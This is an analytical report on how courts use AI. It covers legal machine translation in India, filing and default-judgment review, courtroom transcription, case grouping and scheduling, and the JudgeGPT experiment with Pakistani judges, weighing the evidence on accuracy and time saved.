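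Training on legal text greatly raises a translation model's BLEU score. In *From Scratch to Fine-Tuned*, Barman, Mandal and Naskar (2025) further trained a small general translation model on 50,000 pairs of English and Hindi legal sentences. Its BLEU score rose from 9 to 46, and the best team in the same competition reached 52. The organisers concluded in *Findings of the JUST-NLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that carefully trained models can translate legal text accurately and reliably. BLEU cannot establish that, because some of the gain may have come from learning the habits of the translators who wrote the reference versions. Barman and colleagues also had no human experts check the meaning.

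Singh, Kumar and Ekbal (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems*, tested 37 systems on 5,000 legal sentences. Two language experts then rated the accuracy and fluency of the 20 systems with the highest BLEU scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 84.67 out of 100, although its BLEU score was only 33. The ratings did not always follow BLEU, and the experts slightly preferred a system that scored 22 on BLEU to one that scored 31.

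A rating of 85 is an average score, not the percentage of sentences that were right, and a good average can hide a few disastrous sentences. Quality fell on sentences of more than 35 words. The longest sentence in the test had 54 words, so the test did not cover the very long sentences found in real judgments.

The Mizo results are the most useful for a court, because Singh and colleagues counted specific kinds of mistake. Further training on judgments raised their model's BLEU score from 20 to 27. They then examined 230 test passages containing legal terms, and the model made the same choice as the human translator in 150. In another 50 it kept an English word that the translator had put into Mizo, which makes the text harder to read but seldom changes its legal meaning.

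In five passages, about 2 percent, the model chose a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning. In one, it translated "accused" as a word for "troublemaker", so a translated acquittal would describe the person cleared as a troublemaker. At that rate, a judgment with 100 such passages would have about two serious mistakes. A careful reader could fix that many, but the translation shouldn't be published unchecked.

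Names and numbers caused less trouble. The model copied 97 percent of names, case numbers and dates correctly, though it sometimes changed "District Councils" to "District Council", which could refer to a different body.

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better. Translation of general text has clearly improved. *North Small Translate* (2026) found that a widely used 2024 test was nearly solved for languages with plenty of training data. Translation of legal terms has improved less. The WMT (2025) translation competition's organisers described general translation for such languages as nearly human in quality, but translation in specialised fields such as law as far from solved.

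None of the Indian tests lists SUVAS among the systems it scored. When the Supreme Court was developing its tools, officials aimed for at least 90 percent accuracy, according to ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*. If that meant 90 percent of words were correct, an average sentence would still have about two wrong words.

### Can human vetters keep up?

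The quality of India's published translations therefore depends heavily on the vetters. Allahabad went from at most 12,629 judgments to 100,000 in about two years, so it added at least 3,500 a month. If the average judgment has 2,000 words, that is 7 million words a month. A vetter who carefully checks 5,000 words a day could cover about 110,000 in a month, so the court would need more than 60 full-time vetters. That is feasible for a large court, but a few lawyers working in the evenings could not check that much.

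Payment by volume also rewards speed. The Supreme Court pays 100 rupees, roughly a dollar, per page. A vetter who spends 30 minutes comparing a page with the original earns 200 rupees an hour, while one who skims the Hindi in five minutes earns 1,200. Skimming would catch "holiday approved", which is absurd in a judgment, but not a dropped "not", because the Hindi would still make sense.

Allahabad's entrance test does not quite match the job either. Applicants translate two judgments, which shows that they know both languages and the law, but the job is vetting, which depends on noticing mistakes in fluent text that someone else wrote. The court could test for this by planting a few errors in a draft and seeing who finds them. It could also plant errors in a small sample of ordinary work and publish the share that vetters catch. Readers would learn more from that figure than from a count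 of translated judgments.

Software could help check translations. *TransLaw* (2025), which tested 13 LLMs on Hong Kong judgments, assigns translation to one AI agent and expert review to another. A second model might well catch a missing "not" that a tired vetter overlooks. But if both models were trained on similar text, they may misinterpret "leave" in the same way.

India's government accepts that people need to verify machine translations. Fourteen High Courts were using translation tools by March 2025, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in the Judicial System* (2025), but the Supreme Court reported that nobody had yet assessed the impact of AI in the courts.

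### Compared with what?

For most published judgments, the realistic alternative to machine translation is no translation. Human translators could do better, but before 2023 courts did not hire enough of them to translate even a tenth of the judgments of India's Supreme Court. India's official programmes do not cover Mizo, and Mizo speakers rely on informal spoken accounts of decisions that affect them. A translation with two serious mistakes is usually better than a neighbour's recollection of what the lawyer said.

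The argument against publishing imperfect translations is that people trust an official document more than they trust a neighbour. Someone who reads on a court's website that he has 60 days to leave may stop asking questions. Courts could reduce this danger and still publish the translation by having a lawyer check the order itself, the few lines that set out who must do what by when, even if the rest gets only a quick review. They could also print the English order beside the translation so that anyone helping the litigant can compare the two.

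The alternative to machine translation of evidence depends on the case. In a serious criminal trial, it is a human translator, and saving some money or a few weeks does not justify the extra risk of convicting someone on a mistranslated sentence. Lawyers can still use software to search thousands of foreign-language messages for the few that matter, then have a person translate those properly.

Machine translation is easier to justify in small claims. Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals exclude lawyers, and people file many documents, photographs and social media messages that the other side or the judge may not readily understand. The tribunals are working with Harvey, a legal AI company, on tools to translate documents and summarise the case. In a dispute over a faulty washing machine, a professional translation could easily cost more than the claim. Both parties are also there to object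 if a message is mistranslated, though this protection is weaker if one of them cannot read the original.

The case for software is weakest in live testimony. The tests described above all used written sentences, with no accents, interruptions or background noise, so even their best scores are weak evidence of how well software would translate a frightened witness. A court that cannot find an interpreter for a rare language could reasonably use software to tell someone the date of the next hearing and ask them to repeat it back. For testimony, it should postpone the hearing or bring in an interpreter by video, unless waiting would keep someone in jail. If it must use software, it should keep the original audio so that an interpreter can check the answers before anyone relies on them.

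## Which case-handling tasks can be automated safely?

Software can take over a case-handling task fairly safely when someone is likely to notice its mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Checking new filings for defects usually meets that test. Transcribing testimony often doesn't, because a wrong word can look right. Scheduling doesn't meet it either when a defendant is in jail waiting for a date.

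### Checking new filings

At India's Supreme Court, officials in the registry (the filing office) check new petitions for defects such as a missing annexure. Junaid (2026), in *When Filing Becomes a Battle*, calls for "one-shot" scrutiny, in which the registry would raise every defect at once.

The prototype that the court built with IIT Madras could help with that. It converts scanned pages in an electronic filing into text and checks the petition, annexures, formatting and case details against the filing rules. It then lists possible defects, and registry officials decide what to do about them. According to an official answer to the Parliament of India, 200 Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file at the Supreme Court, have access to the prototype. The announced benefits are earlier detection and faster correction of defects, but the Press Information Bureau gives no measured saving.

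A false alarm from software that checks filings for defects usually takes a lawyer a few minutes to resolve, and an official who checks the filing anyway can still find a defect the software missed. A false alarm could make a petition late if it was filed on the last day before a deadline, but the court can remove that risk by counting the date of the first submission.

### Catching bad default judgments

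Some filings need a check on their substance, especially requests for default judgments, which nobody is there to contest. In California's debt collection cases, fewer than 9 percent of defendants respond, so only the court is likely to notice that a debt is too old to sue over. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive as many as 30,000 of these requests each year and have a few minutes to review each one.

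In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases that a California court had decided in favour of debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. The court should have required the plaintiff to amend its papers first in 37 cases, reduced the amount in four, and refused judgment in another four because of major defects, such as a lawsuit filed too late. The researchers also examined 100 cases in which a plaintiff had requested a default judgment. Six had major defects, but the court rejected none of the 100 for failing the requirements the researchers checked.

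The researchers then built an assistant to find such defects. Suppose a borrower made her last payment in March 2019 and a debt buyer sued her in June 2023. California allows four years, so the lawsuit is three months late, but the two dates may be far apart in a file that averages 55 pages. The assistant works through the file as follows:

1. It converts every page into text and stores each page with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
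2. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages whose numbers best match the question.
3. An LLM, GPT-4.1, picks out quotes and tables from those pages that bear on the requirement.
4. Ordinary search software looks for each quote in the original file, replaces the LLM's version with the exact text, and discards anything it cannot find.
5. The LLM uses the surviving passages to mark the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explain why. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the page it came from.

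The fourth step prevents the assistant from citing an invented quote, but it doesn't help if the second step misses a page, such as one that records a later payment. Such misses were rare in the 20 cases the researchers used for development.

On its own, the assistant was right 86 percent of the time about the payment date and time limit, its worst result, and 98 percent of the time about whether the file contained a valid sworn declaration, its best. These scores are less impressive when compared with those of a reviewer who approved everything. That reviewer would have scored 100 percent on the declaration, because every case in the test had a valid one, and 84 percent on the payment date without catching any defects.

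Counting the defects people caught is more useful. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, which produced 217 case reviews in each group. Students with the assistant caught 34 of 35 defects in the payment date or time limit, and students without it caught 32. The assisted group also wrongly rejected fewer sound cases on this requirement, about 24 compared with 44. The assistant helped most when a plaintiff requested more money than the original complaint had claimed. The assisted group caught 18 of these 19 cases and the other group caught 11, but the assisted group also rejected about six more sound cases.

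Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and review time fell by 26 percent. On two requirements, assisted students caught slightly fewer defects, a difference of only one or two cases. Swapping the defendants' names for ones associated with different races and genders barely changed the assistant's accuracy.

The study shows that AI can help people catch errors of the kind this court missed, but not that AI is necessary to catch them. Students caught 79 percent of the major defects without the assistant and 86 percent with it. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while court staff had no standard checklist and sometimes only four minutes. A checklist and more time might therefore provide much of the improvement. But the assistant may help more when a reviewer has only four minutes, which is too little time to read 55 pages carefully.

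The time saving is modest. Saving a quarter of the four minutes spent on each request comes to 500 hours a year over 30,000 requests, or about a quarter of one full-time job. Staff would spend some of that time reviewing amended papers, because plaintiffs can correct many of the defects and try again. Protecting absent defendants is a better reason to adopt the assistant. If it misses a defect, they are no worse off than before, as long as staff keep checking the papers themselves. A four-hour experiment cannot show whether staff would keep checking after months of mostly good recommendations, and the researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

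### Turning speech into a record

Judges in Kerala used to write down testimony by hand or dictate it to a typist, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*. With Adalat AI, the witness speaks into a microphone and the text appears on a screen. Adalat AI's co-founder Utkarsh Saxena told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that work that took 5 to 10 minutes now takes seconds.

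Courts differ in how they check AI transcripts. Kerala's policy requires judges to verify every transcript, as Rizwan (2025) reports in *Can AI Comprehend The Complexities Of Indian Courtrooms?* India's Supreme Court uses a different service, TERES, for its major constitutional cases, and people validate the text. Karnataka uses TERES without this check, according to DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab's *AI for Justice* (2026).

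Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), a summary of a talk, credits the transcription tool with making judges two to three times as productive in randomised trials. J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity* describes a pilot that randomly assigned 80 courtrooms in Odisha, and plans for a statewide trial, but gives no results. The claimed gains are also large for a transcription tool. Even if it eliminated all the time judges spend making records, their output would double only if that work had taken up half their time, and triple only if it had taken two-thirds. This is conceivable for a judge who writes out testimony by hand all day, but judges also read files, hear arguments and write judgments.

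DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that Indian courts often run pilots with no agreed measure of success and no end date. Adalat AI is free for courts, so a court can easily keep using it without finding out how much it helps, and could come to depend on it before anyone has published results.

England plans to measure the accuracy of AI transcription. Its courts service is testing Justice Transcribe, an in-house system, on Crown Court proceedings, the Law Gazette reports. Contractors currently make these transcripts, and the study will test whether AI can meet the required standard faster and at lower cost, according to Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records*.

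The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. It counts the words that the software substitutes (S), deletes (D) or inserts (I), and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) show in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that a transcript's error rate is a poor measure of whether it preserves the speaker's meaning. If a suspect says "I was at home", the transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both have an error rate of 25 percent.

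Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents. Each sample was about five minutes of conversation, recorded in a quiet room with the speaker's own microphone. Errors made up about 10 percent of the transcripts. This is not unusually bad, since the best current systems get about 2 percent of words wrong when people read aloud and 5 to 12 percent in spontaneous speech. The researchers had no comparison group with a standard accent, so they could not determine how much of the 10 percent was due to accent. In an earlier study by Harrington that made this comparison, software performed worse for speakers from West Yorkshire than for speakers of standard southern English.

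Many of the mistakes would be hard to spot. About a quarter of the substitutions made sense in context and sounded like the original but changed its meaning. There were nearly 200 of these per hour of testimony. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and "both of us" became "both of you". The software also left out one stretch of about 50 words. In 69 places the researchers could not make out what the speaker had said, but the software produced text for 57 of them.

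Listening to the recording while reading the transcript is a weaker check than it seems, because people tend to hear the words they have just read. Harrington and colleagues, who are trained in phonetics, still missed errors in their first rounds of checking. In a related pilot, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong pronouns and place names. A judge checking a transcript at the end of a long day is unlikely to do better.

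Transcription mistakes matter most on appeal, because appeal judges usually read the record instead of hearing the witnesses again. Suppose a lawyer asks the main witness, a shopkeeper, whether he saw the knife, and the transcript changes his "I did" to "I didn't". The trial judge, who heard the real answer, convicts. The appeal judges read that the shopkeeper never saw the knife, and they may overturn a sound conviction. The opposite mistake can remove an answer that helped the defendant, and with it his best argument. The recording could settle the matter, but only if the court has kept it and somebody suspects the transcript is wrong.

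Courts should therefore keep the audio and read the text back to witnesses before they leave. If the parties dispute a passage, someone who hasn't seen the machine's version should transcribe it again. An unchecked transcript is more acceptable for a crime victim who wants to follow what happened in court and might otherwise have to pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for a commercial one. The unchecked transcript should carry a warning that it is not the official record.

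### Grouping similar cases

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court hears an extraordinary appeal only if the legal issue matters beyond the parties, a condition called general repercussion. The court's Victor system reads incoming appeals and helps staff sort them by issue, as Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas explain in *Uma análise da adequação normativa e constitucional do Projeto Victor*. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has used a system called Athos since 2019 to find and group cases that raise the same question. That court's precedents unit can then propose a question for the judges to decide once for the whole group.

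Settling a shared legal question once can save far more work than handling each case a little faster. If 5,000 customers challenge the same bank fee, one ruling can settle the legal question for all of them. Victor seems to save considerable time, but the evidence comes from court statistics rather than a controlled trial, so other changes at the court could explain part of the time saved.

Grouping becomes risky when a case only looks similar to the others. One of the 5,000 customers may also say that the bank forged her signature. Software that matches wording could easily put her with the rest, since most of her appeal is about the fee. If the bank wins the main case, she could then lose without anyone considering the forgery. A staff member who skims a group of 5,000 probably won't notice that her case is different, but she would know, so the court should tell people when it groups their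 cases and give them a quick way to object.

India's Supreme Court could start with a simpler kind of sorting, separating ordinary bail applications from those of people appealing against a conviction. Justice Dipankar Datta complained that the court's registry fails to do this, according to LiveLaw's *AI May Assist* (2026). The difference matters because a person awaiting trial is still presumed innocent. The software would only need to find out whether a court has convicted the applicant, and a judge would see any mistake as soon as they opened the file.

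### Deciding what gets heard first

Scheduling software uses facts such as a case's type, age and expected length to produce a list of hearings. India's Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026 that would allow AI to prepare these lists and prioritise cases, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. Chief Justice Surya Kant has said such technologies can help reduce delays, but this is a forecast rather than a measured result.

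Much of the work of scheduling hearings can be automated safely. Software can avoid booking a lawyer into two courtrooms at once, and if it makes a mistake, the lawyer will complain. But scheduling affects rights when delay does harm that a later ruling cannot undo, as when a defendant is waiting in jail or a family's house is demolished before the court hears their challenge.

Software that ranks cases by urgency also depends on what lawyers write. Eklavya Dwivedi, an Advocate-on-Record, told the Supreme Court Observer that pleadings are often slanted towards the client, and suggested that courts might have to penalise inaccurate ones with costs. Without such penalties, lawyers will learn which phrases move a case up the list, and people without lawyers will fall behind. It would be safer to rank cases by facts the court can verify, such as whether the defendant is in custody or when a demolition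 is due, and to let anyone ask an official for an earlier date.

Assigning cases to judges is even more sensitive, because judges differ. In India the Chief Justice, as "Master of the Roster", decides which judges hear which cases. Dwivedi thinks AI could make this power more transparent, and sees no great danger in using it for listing. He is right that a published rule would be easier to scrutinise than one person's discretion, but such a rule doesn't require AI. A lottery among the judges qualified to hear a case would be just as transparent and much harder to manipulate.

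### Faster courts and cheaper lawsuits

Even if all these tools work, backlogs may not shrink, because the number of new cases can also grow. Datta said that annual filings at India's Supreme Court rose from about 40,000 in 2018 to 75,000 in 2025, while the maximum number of judges rose only from 31 to 34. Filings per authorized judge therefore rose from about 1,300 to 2,200. He concluded that AI can assist but cannot make up for the shortage of judges. He did not blame AI for the rise in filings, and his comparison starts four years before ChatGPT came out.

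The evidence of a link is better in the United States. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers filed 11.3 percent of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 percent of those after it. Their share had been nearly flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year.

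Total filings grew by only 2.9 percent because lawyers filed slightly fewer cases. But the number of self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases can be the hardest to handle, rose from an average of 4,152 per quarter to 6,423.

The timing alone cannot prove that AI caused this, so Cohen-Sasson also checked complaints from two large categories of case for signs of AI writing: uniform sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints written without a court form, the share with strong signs rose by 13.9 percentage points. If the same rise held for all self-represented plaintiffs, it would amount to about 900 complaints a quarter, well short of the increase of nearly 2,300. But the method misses people who only asked a chatbot how to sue or who rewrote its draft, so AI's real share could be much larger.

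The flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61 percent of those that had ended, compared with 54 percent of the others. There was no sign that the flagged complaints won more often. AI may make weak claims easier to file, or it may produce bad complaints for people with good claims. Some plaintiffs who use AI will still win cases they could not have brought before, but a court that counts only its backlog would treat those cases as a problem.

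AI can also make it cheaper for companies to sue, and Worledge and colleagues expect debt buyers to use it to file more cases. The researchers' AI assistant cut review time by 26 percent, which would let the same court staff handle about 35 percent more requests. If debt buyers filed 35 percent more, that would cancel out the time saved, although the court would still catch more of the bad claims.

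## Does generative AI help judges resolve more cases without loss of quality?

Generative AI can probably save judges some time at very little cost, but nobody has reliably measured how many more cases it helps them resolve. The largest experiment took place in Pakistan, where judges used JudgeGPT, a chatbot that researchers built for the country's trial courts. The researchers estimate that it raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3 percent in a typical district, without more appeals or worse writing. The comparison behind that estimate is weaker than the experiment's size suggests, and appeals and writing quality are weak evidence of whether the decisions were right.

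### The JudgeGPT experiment

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, describe an experiment with 1,559 volunteers from 118 of these courts, about half of the country's trial judges. They assigned the judges at random to three groups:

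- The trained group (1,197 judges) got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it. In six evening lectures and several assignments, the judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the answers against the sources.
- The access-only group (180 judges) got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- The control group (182 judges) took the general course and did not get JudgeGPT.

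Every group could earn a certificate and an invitation to a symposium in Zurich, so attention from foreign researchers alone should not explain differences between the groups.

When a judge asks JudgeGPT a question, such as whether someone the police later added to a smuggling case can get bail, the software turns it into search terms. It then searches 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, which the researchers had split into short passages. It adds the ten passages with the closest wording to the question, along with a hidden instruction to cite only the cases provided. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then writes an answer with footnotes that open the passages. A keyword search can miss a judgment that uses different words, and a passage cited in a footnote may not support the answer even though the passage is real.

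Training raised judges' use of the tool about fourfold. After 40 weeks, judges in the trained group had typed more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 in the access-only group. Part of that gap may be due to timing, because most of the trained group started in 2024, while the whole access-only group started in February 2025, when judges could find better chatbots elsewhere.

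Timing also affects the survey results on how often judges use AI. About three months after the course, 55 percent of the control group said they used generative AI at work at least once or twice a week, and the share was 13 percentage points higher in the trained group. When the researchers counted only the trained judges who started at the same time as the control group, the difference shrank to 8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

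The number of active JudgeGPT users later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. Judges may have moved to newer chatbots, but some may have found that JudgeGPT did not save them enough time.

### What did judges ask it to do?

The researchers had an LLM classify the conversations of 805 judges. On average, 40 percent of a judge's conversations were general legal questions, such as how long someone has to apply for a review. Judges asked JudgeGPT to improve text they had written in 17 percent of conversations, to write new text in 15 percent, and to provide statutes or precedents in 12 percent. In 8 percent, they asked what the decision should be in a particular case.

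The researchers also classified the role judges gave JudgeGPT. In about 17 percent of conversations, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the tool only to write or edit it. In about 18 percent, the judge handed over the decision, the reasoning or the writing of an order, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" If the 18 percent share held for all 135,000 conversations up to May 2026, about 24,000 would be requests of this kind.

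The logs do not record what the judges did with the answers. A judge who had already decided and wanted a second opinion might type the same question as one who planned to copy the reply. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. This fairly describes most conversations, but it is too reassuring about nearly a fifth of them.

Training shifted judges towards safer tasks. Compared with the access-only group, trained judges asked for more help improving and summarising text and asked fewer general legal questions. The course had warned that chatbots are especially likely to invent answers to such questions.

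### Where the 6.3 percent comes from

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district and year, not by judge, so the researchers could not simply compare judges who had the tool with judges who didn't. They instead calculated what share of each district's judges had received JudgeGPT and its course in March 2024, and tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases that year:

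Cases resolved = the district's usual level + the national change that year + β × (share of judges trained, in 2024 only) + adjustments for staffing

Training all of a district's judges instead of none would lead the district to resolve an estimated 9,239 more cases a year (β). In the median district, about 20 percent of judges were trained, which implies about 1,848 extra cases (0.2 × 9,239), or 6.3 percent of the 29,201 that a district resolved in an average year.

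The 6.3 percent rise comes from only a fifth of the judges. In an average district of about 20 judges, each trained judge would have to resolve 462 more cases a year, or 38 a month, to produce that rise. The average judge in the experiment had been deciding 115 a month, so the gain per trained judge would be about a third.

That gain is hard to reconcile with how little the judges used the tool. From March to August 2024, when only the first wave of judges had accounts, they averaged about ten conversations a month each, so each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra resolved cases on average. That is a lot, even though an answer about bail can help with several similar applications and a judge can reuse a good template. The monthly gain while they had access would have to be even larger, because they had no access in January and February.

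### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

The lottery determined which volunteers got JudgeGPT first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. According to the experiment's design document, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in the first wave. The researchers gave 487 of them immediate access and scheduled the other 492 for September.

Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, 12 judges sign up and six get early access, a share of 30 percent. In the other, two sign up and one gets access, a share of 5 percent. Most of the difference in shares comes from how keen the judges were to sign up. If the first district has an energetic senior judge who urges colleagues to take courses and clear old cases, it will resolve more cases in 2024 even if JudgeGPT is useless. The regressions adjust for the number of judges and vacancies but not for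 the number of volunteers, so they could overestimate JudgeGPT's effect.

Mehmood and colleagues offer some evidence that districts with more trained judges were comparable to the others. The districts did not differ significantly in 2023, and their earlier trends were similar. But in 2024, resolved cases rose by half across the country, from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million. The average district resolved about 14,000 more cases, which is more than seven times the effect the researchers attribute to JudgeGPT. Criminal cases accounted for most of the rise, and the tool's estimated effect was also larger in criminal cases. If other causes of the rise were stronger in districts with more trained judges, the estimate would wrongly include their effect as part of JudgeGPT's.

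The exposure data also appear to contain an error. The variable is a share of judges, so it cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics give it a maximum of 48 and a mean of 1.68. The mistake may be only in the table. But if the main calculation used those values, a few districts with impossible numbers could largely determine the result. At the estimated rate, a district with the value 48 would resolve about 443,000 extra cases a year. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, which suggests that no single region produces the whole effect, but the size of the estimate could still be badly wrong.

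A calculation based on the number of trained judges instead of their share also gives a positive result, but a much less certain one. It implies that doubling the number of trained judges in a district would add about 15,000 resolved cases a year. In a district with five trained judges, which is about average, each of the five additional ones would have to account for about 3,000 extra cases, twice what a judge normally resolves in a year. Large districts whose totals rose sharply for other reasons probably affect this estimate too.

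Other problems could make the benefit of AI look too small. The judges who had to wait got JudgeGPT in September, so some of the comparison judges had it for the last months of 2024. Others could use ordinary chatbots throughout. The experiment therefore partly compares one kind of AI use with another, rather than AI with no AI.

The researchers also had some freedom to choose this calculation. Ash and Mehmood mentioned case disposal rates when they registered the trial, but the more detailed plan reproduced in the paper does not list them among its main outcomes. Mehmood and colleagues explain that the court records became available later.

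The results point towards some gain, but courts should not use 6.3 percent as a forecast. The first wave would have offered a much better test if the courts had counted cases by judge. Researchers could then have compared the 487 judges who had early access with the 492 who were waiting, from March to August 2024. The survey before the experiment asked judges how many cases they had decided in the past month, but the paper reports no comparison of their answers to that question afterwards.

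JudgeGPT's model is also old. A current model would summarise and search the law more accurately, so repeating the experiment could show a larger gain. According to the news site Nukta, Pakistan's Supreme Court has cited a study in which GPT-4 made things up in 58 percent of its legal outputs, though JudgeGPT's document search should have made this less common. But judges who seldom catch a mistake have less reason to keep checking, so with a more accurate model they might miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Free chatbots have also improved, which leaves less for a special court tool to add.

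### Were the decisions as good?

The appeal rate barely changed. About 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal within the district courts, and in the median district this fell by an estimated 0.2 per 1,000, or less than 1 percent. Rushed decisions might lead to more appeals, so this is mildly reassuring.

But most people who lose never appeal, and someone who cannot afford to may have to accept a wrong decision. The appeal rate also depends on which extra cases the judges resolved. Suppose JudgeGPT mainly helped them clear uncontested cases, which nobody appeals. Adding 6.3 percent more of these would lower the rate from 19.4 to about 18.2 per 1,000 even if nothing else changed. The estimated rate is 19.2, so the other cases would have been appealed about 5 percent more often than before. If the extra cases were ordinary ones, there was no such increase. The published totals don't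 show which kind of cases the judges added.

The data's cutoff may also make the tool look better than it is, because someone who lost a case in December 2024 might not have appealed until January. But a clearly reasoned judgment can help the loser find a real mistake, so better judgments might lead to more appeals and make the tool look worse. Reversals by higher courts would be a better measure, but they may take years.

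The researchers also had GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later judgment better in about 59 percent of comparisons for trained judges who used JudgeGPT, and in 42 percent for the control group. The sample was only 259 judges, and a stricter statistical test could not rule out that JudgeGPT made no difference. There was no detectable change in the judgments' length, readability, number of legal arguments, or biased language about women or religion.

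Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the comparisons. They agreed with GPT-5-mini 71 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent of the time, so the model judged legal writing about as well as another lawyer. It may still favour the polished style of a related model. A bigger problem is that neither the lawyers nor the model saw the evidence. A judgment that leaves out awkward testimony can read better than one that tries to address it. The judges also submitted these judgments as coursework, so they could have chosen their best.

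AI-detection software classified about 15 percent of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated. The share was an estimated 8.5 percentage points higher for trained judges who used JudgeGPT. AI text was evidently entering Pakistani judgments regardless of the experiment, which is an argument for giving judges a supervised tool and teaching them to use it.

### Cheap enough to work with a small gain

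JudgeGPT cost about $6.50 a month per active user to run, or $78 a year, while a Pakistani judge earns about $12,300 a year. To estimate the savings, Mehmood and colleagues compare ten judges without the tool with eight judges who use it. If each of the eight resolves a third more cases, they can do the work of ten. The courts would save two salaries, about $24,600, and pay $624 for the tool, for a net saving of about $38.50 for every dollar spent.

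This figure depends on the doubtful gain of one third, and it leaves out the work of building the tool, training judges and supporting users. A country with so few judges is unlikely to cut posts, so the benefit would be shorter queues instead of lower spending.

The tool could be worthwhile with a smaller gain, though. Its running cost is about 0.6 percent of a judge's salary, so it pays for itself if each judge resolves about nine more cases a year. Even if the full cost were $20 a month, 27 more cases would be enough. The tool must also not cause many wrong decisions, which is a harder condition to meet, and this calculation leaves out the harm those decisions would do to litigants.

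### How American judges use it

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) ran the survey of US federal judges that Ho and Martin described, and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They emailed a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 60 percent of the respondents had used AI in their work, and about a third of those had used it only rarely.

The low response rate makes the estimate very uncertain. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply used AI, the share of AI users in the sample would be 14 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who are interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, and some users may have preferred not to admit it. Only six appeals judges replied, which is too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts.

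Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by reviewing documents, at about 16 percent. Judges used tools made for lawyers, such as the AI features of the legal database Westlaw, more than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. That is sensible if the tools link their answers to real cases, but judges still have to check the linked cases.

Few of these judges have had the kind of training that made such a difference in Pakistan. About 46 percent said their court administration had not offered any, and another 16 percent were not sure. Three-quarters of those offered training attended, so a lack of courses seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI use by their staff, while a fifth formally prohibited it.

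The National Center for State Courts surveyed a more enthusiastic group, judges it had identified as early adopters. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that all of them used generative AI and found it most useful for administrative work such as planning educational events and drafting speeches. Some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work. Help with speeches will do little to reduce a backlog, and neither survey measured how many cases the judges resolved.

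### A tax ruling and a family case in England

In August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to help produce the First-tier Tribunal's ruling in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Eleven taxpayers were challenging tax bills over offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake, and wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over more documents. McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on a private system for judges, mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research.

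McNall said the case suited this approach because both sides had set out their positions entirely in writing, there was no hearing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The ruling did require judgement. He found HMRC's search for documents inadequate and ordered another one, but limited its scope and refused to order the release of HMRC's internal papers and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities. He said the weighing of arguments and the terms of the order were entirely his own.

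McNall did not estimate how much time he saved. His disclosure is still useful because a taxpayer who thinks the ruling overlooked an argument knows that a summary might have left it out.

Some English judges use AI only after writing a judgment. In family cases, a published judgment often has to hide who the people are. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court, said the judge writes the judgment in the normal way and AI then suggests changes to anonymise it, which the judge can accept or reject.

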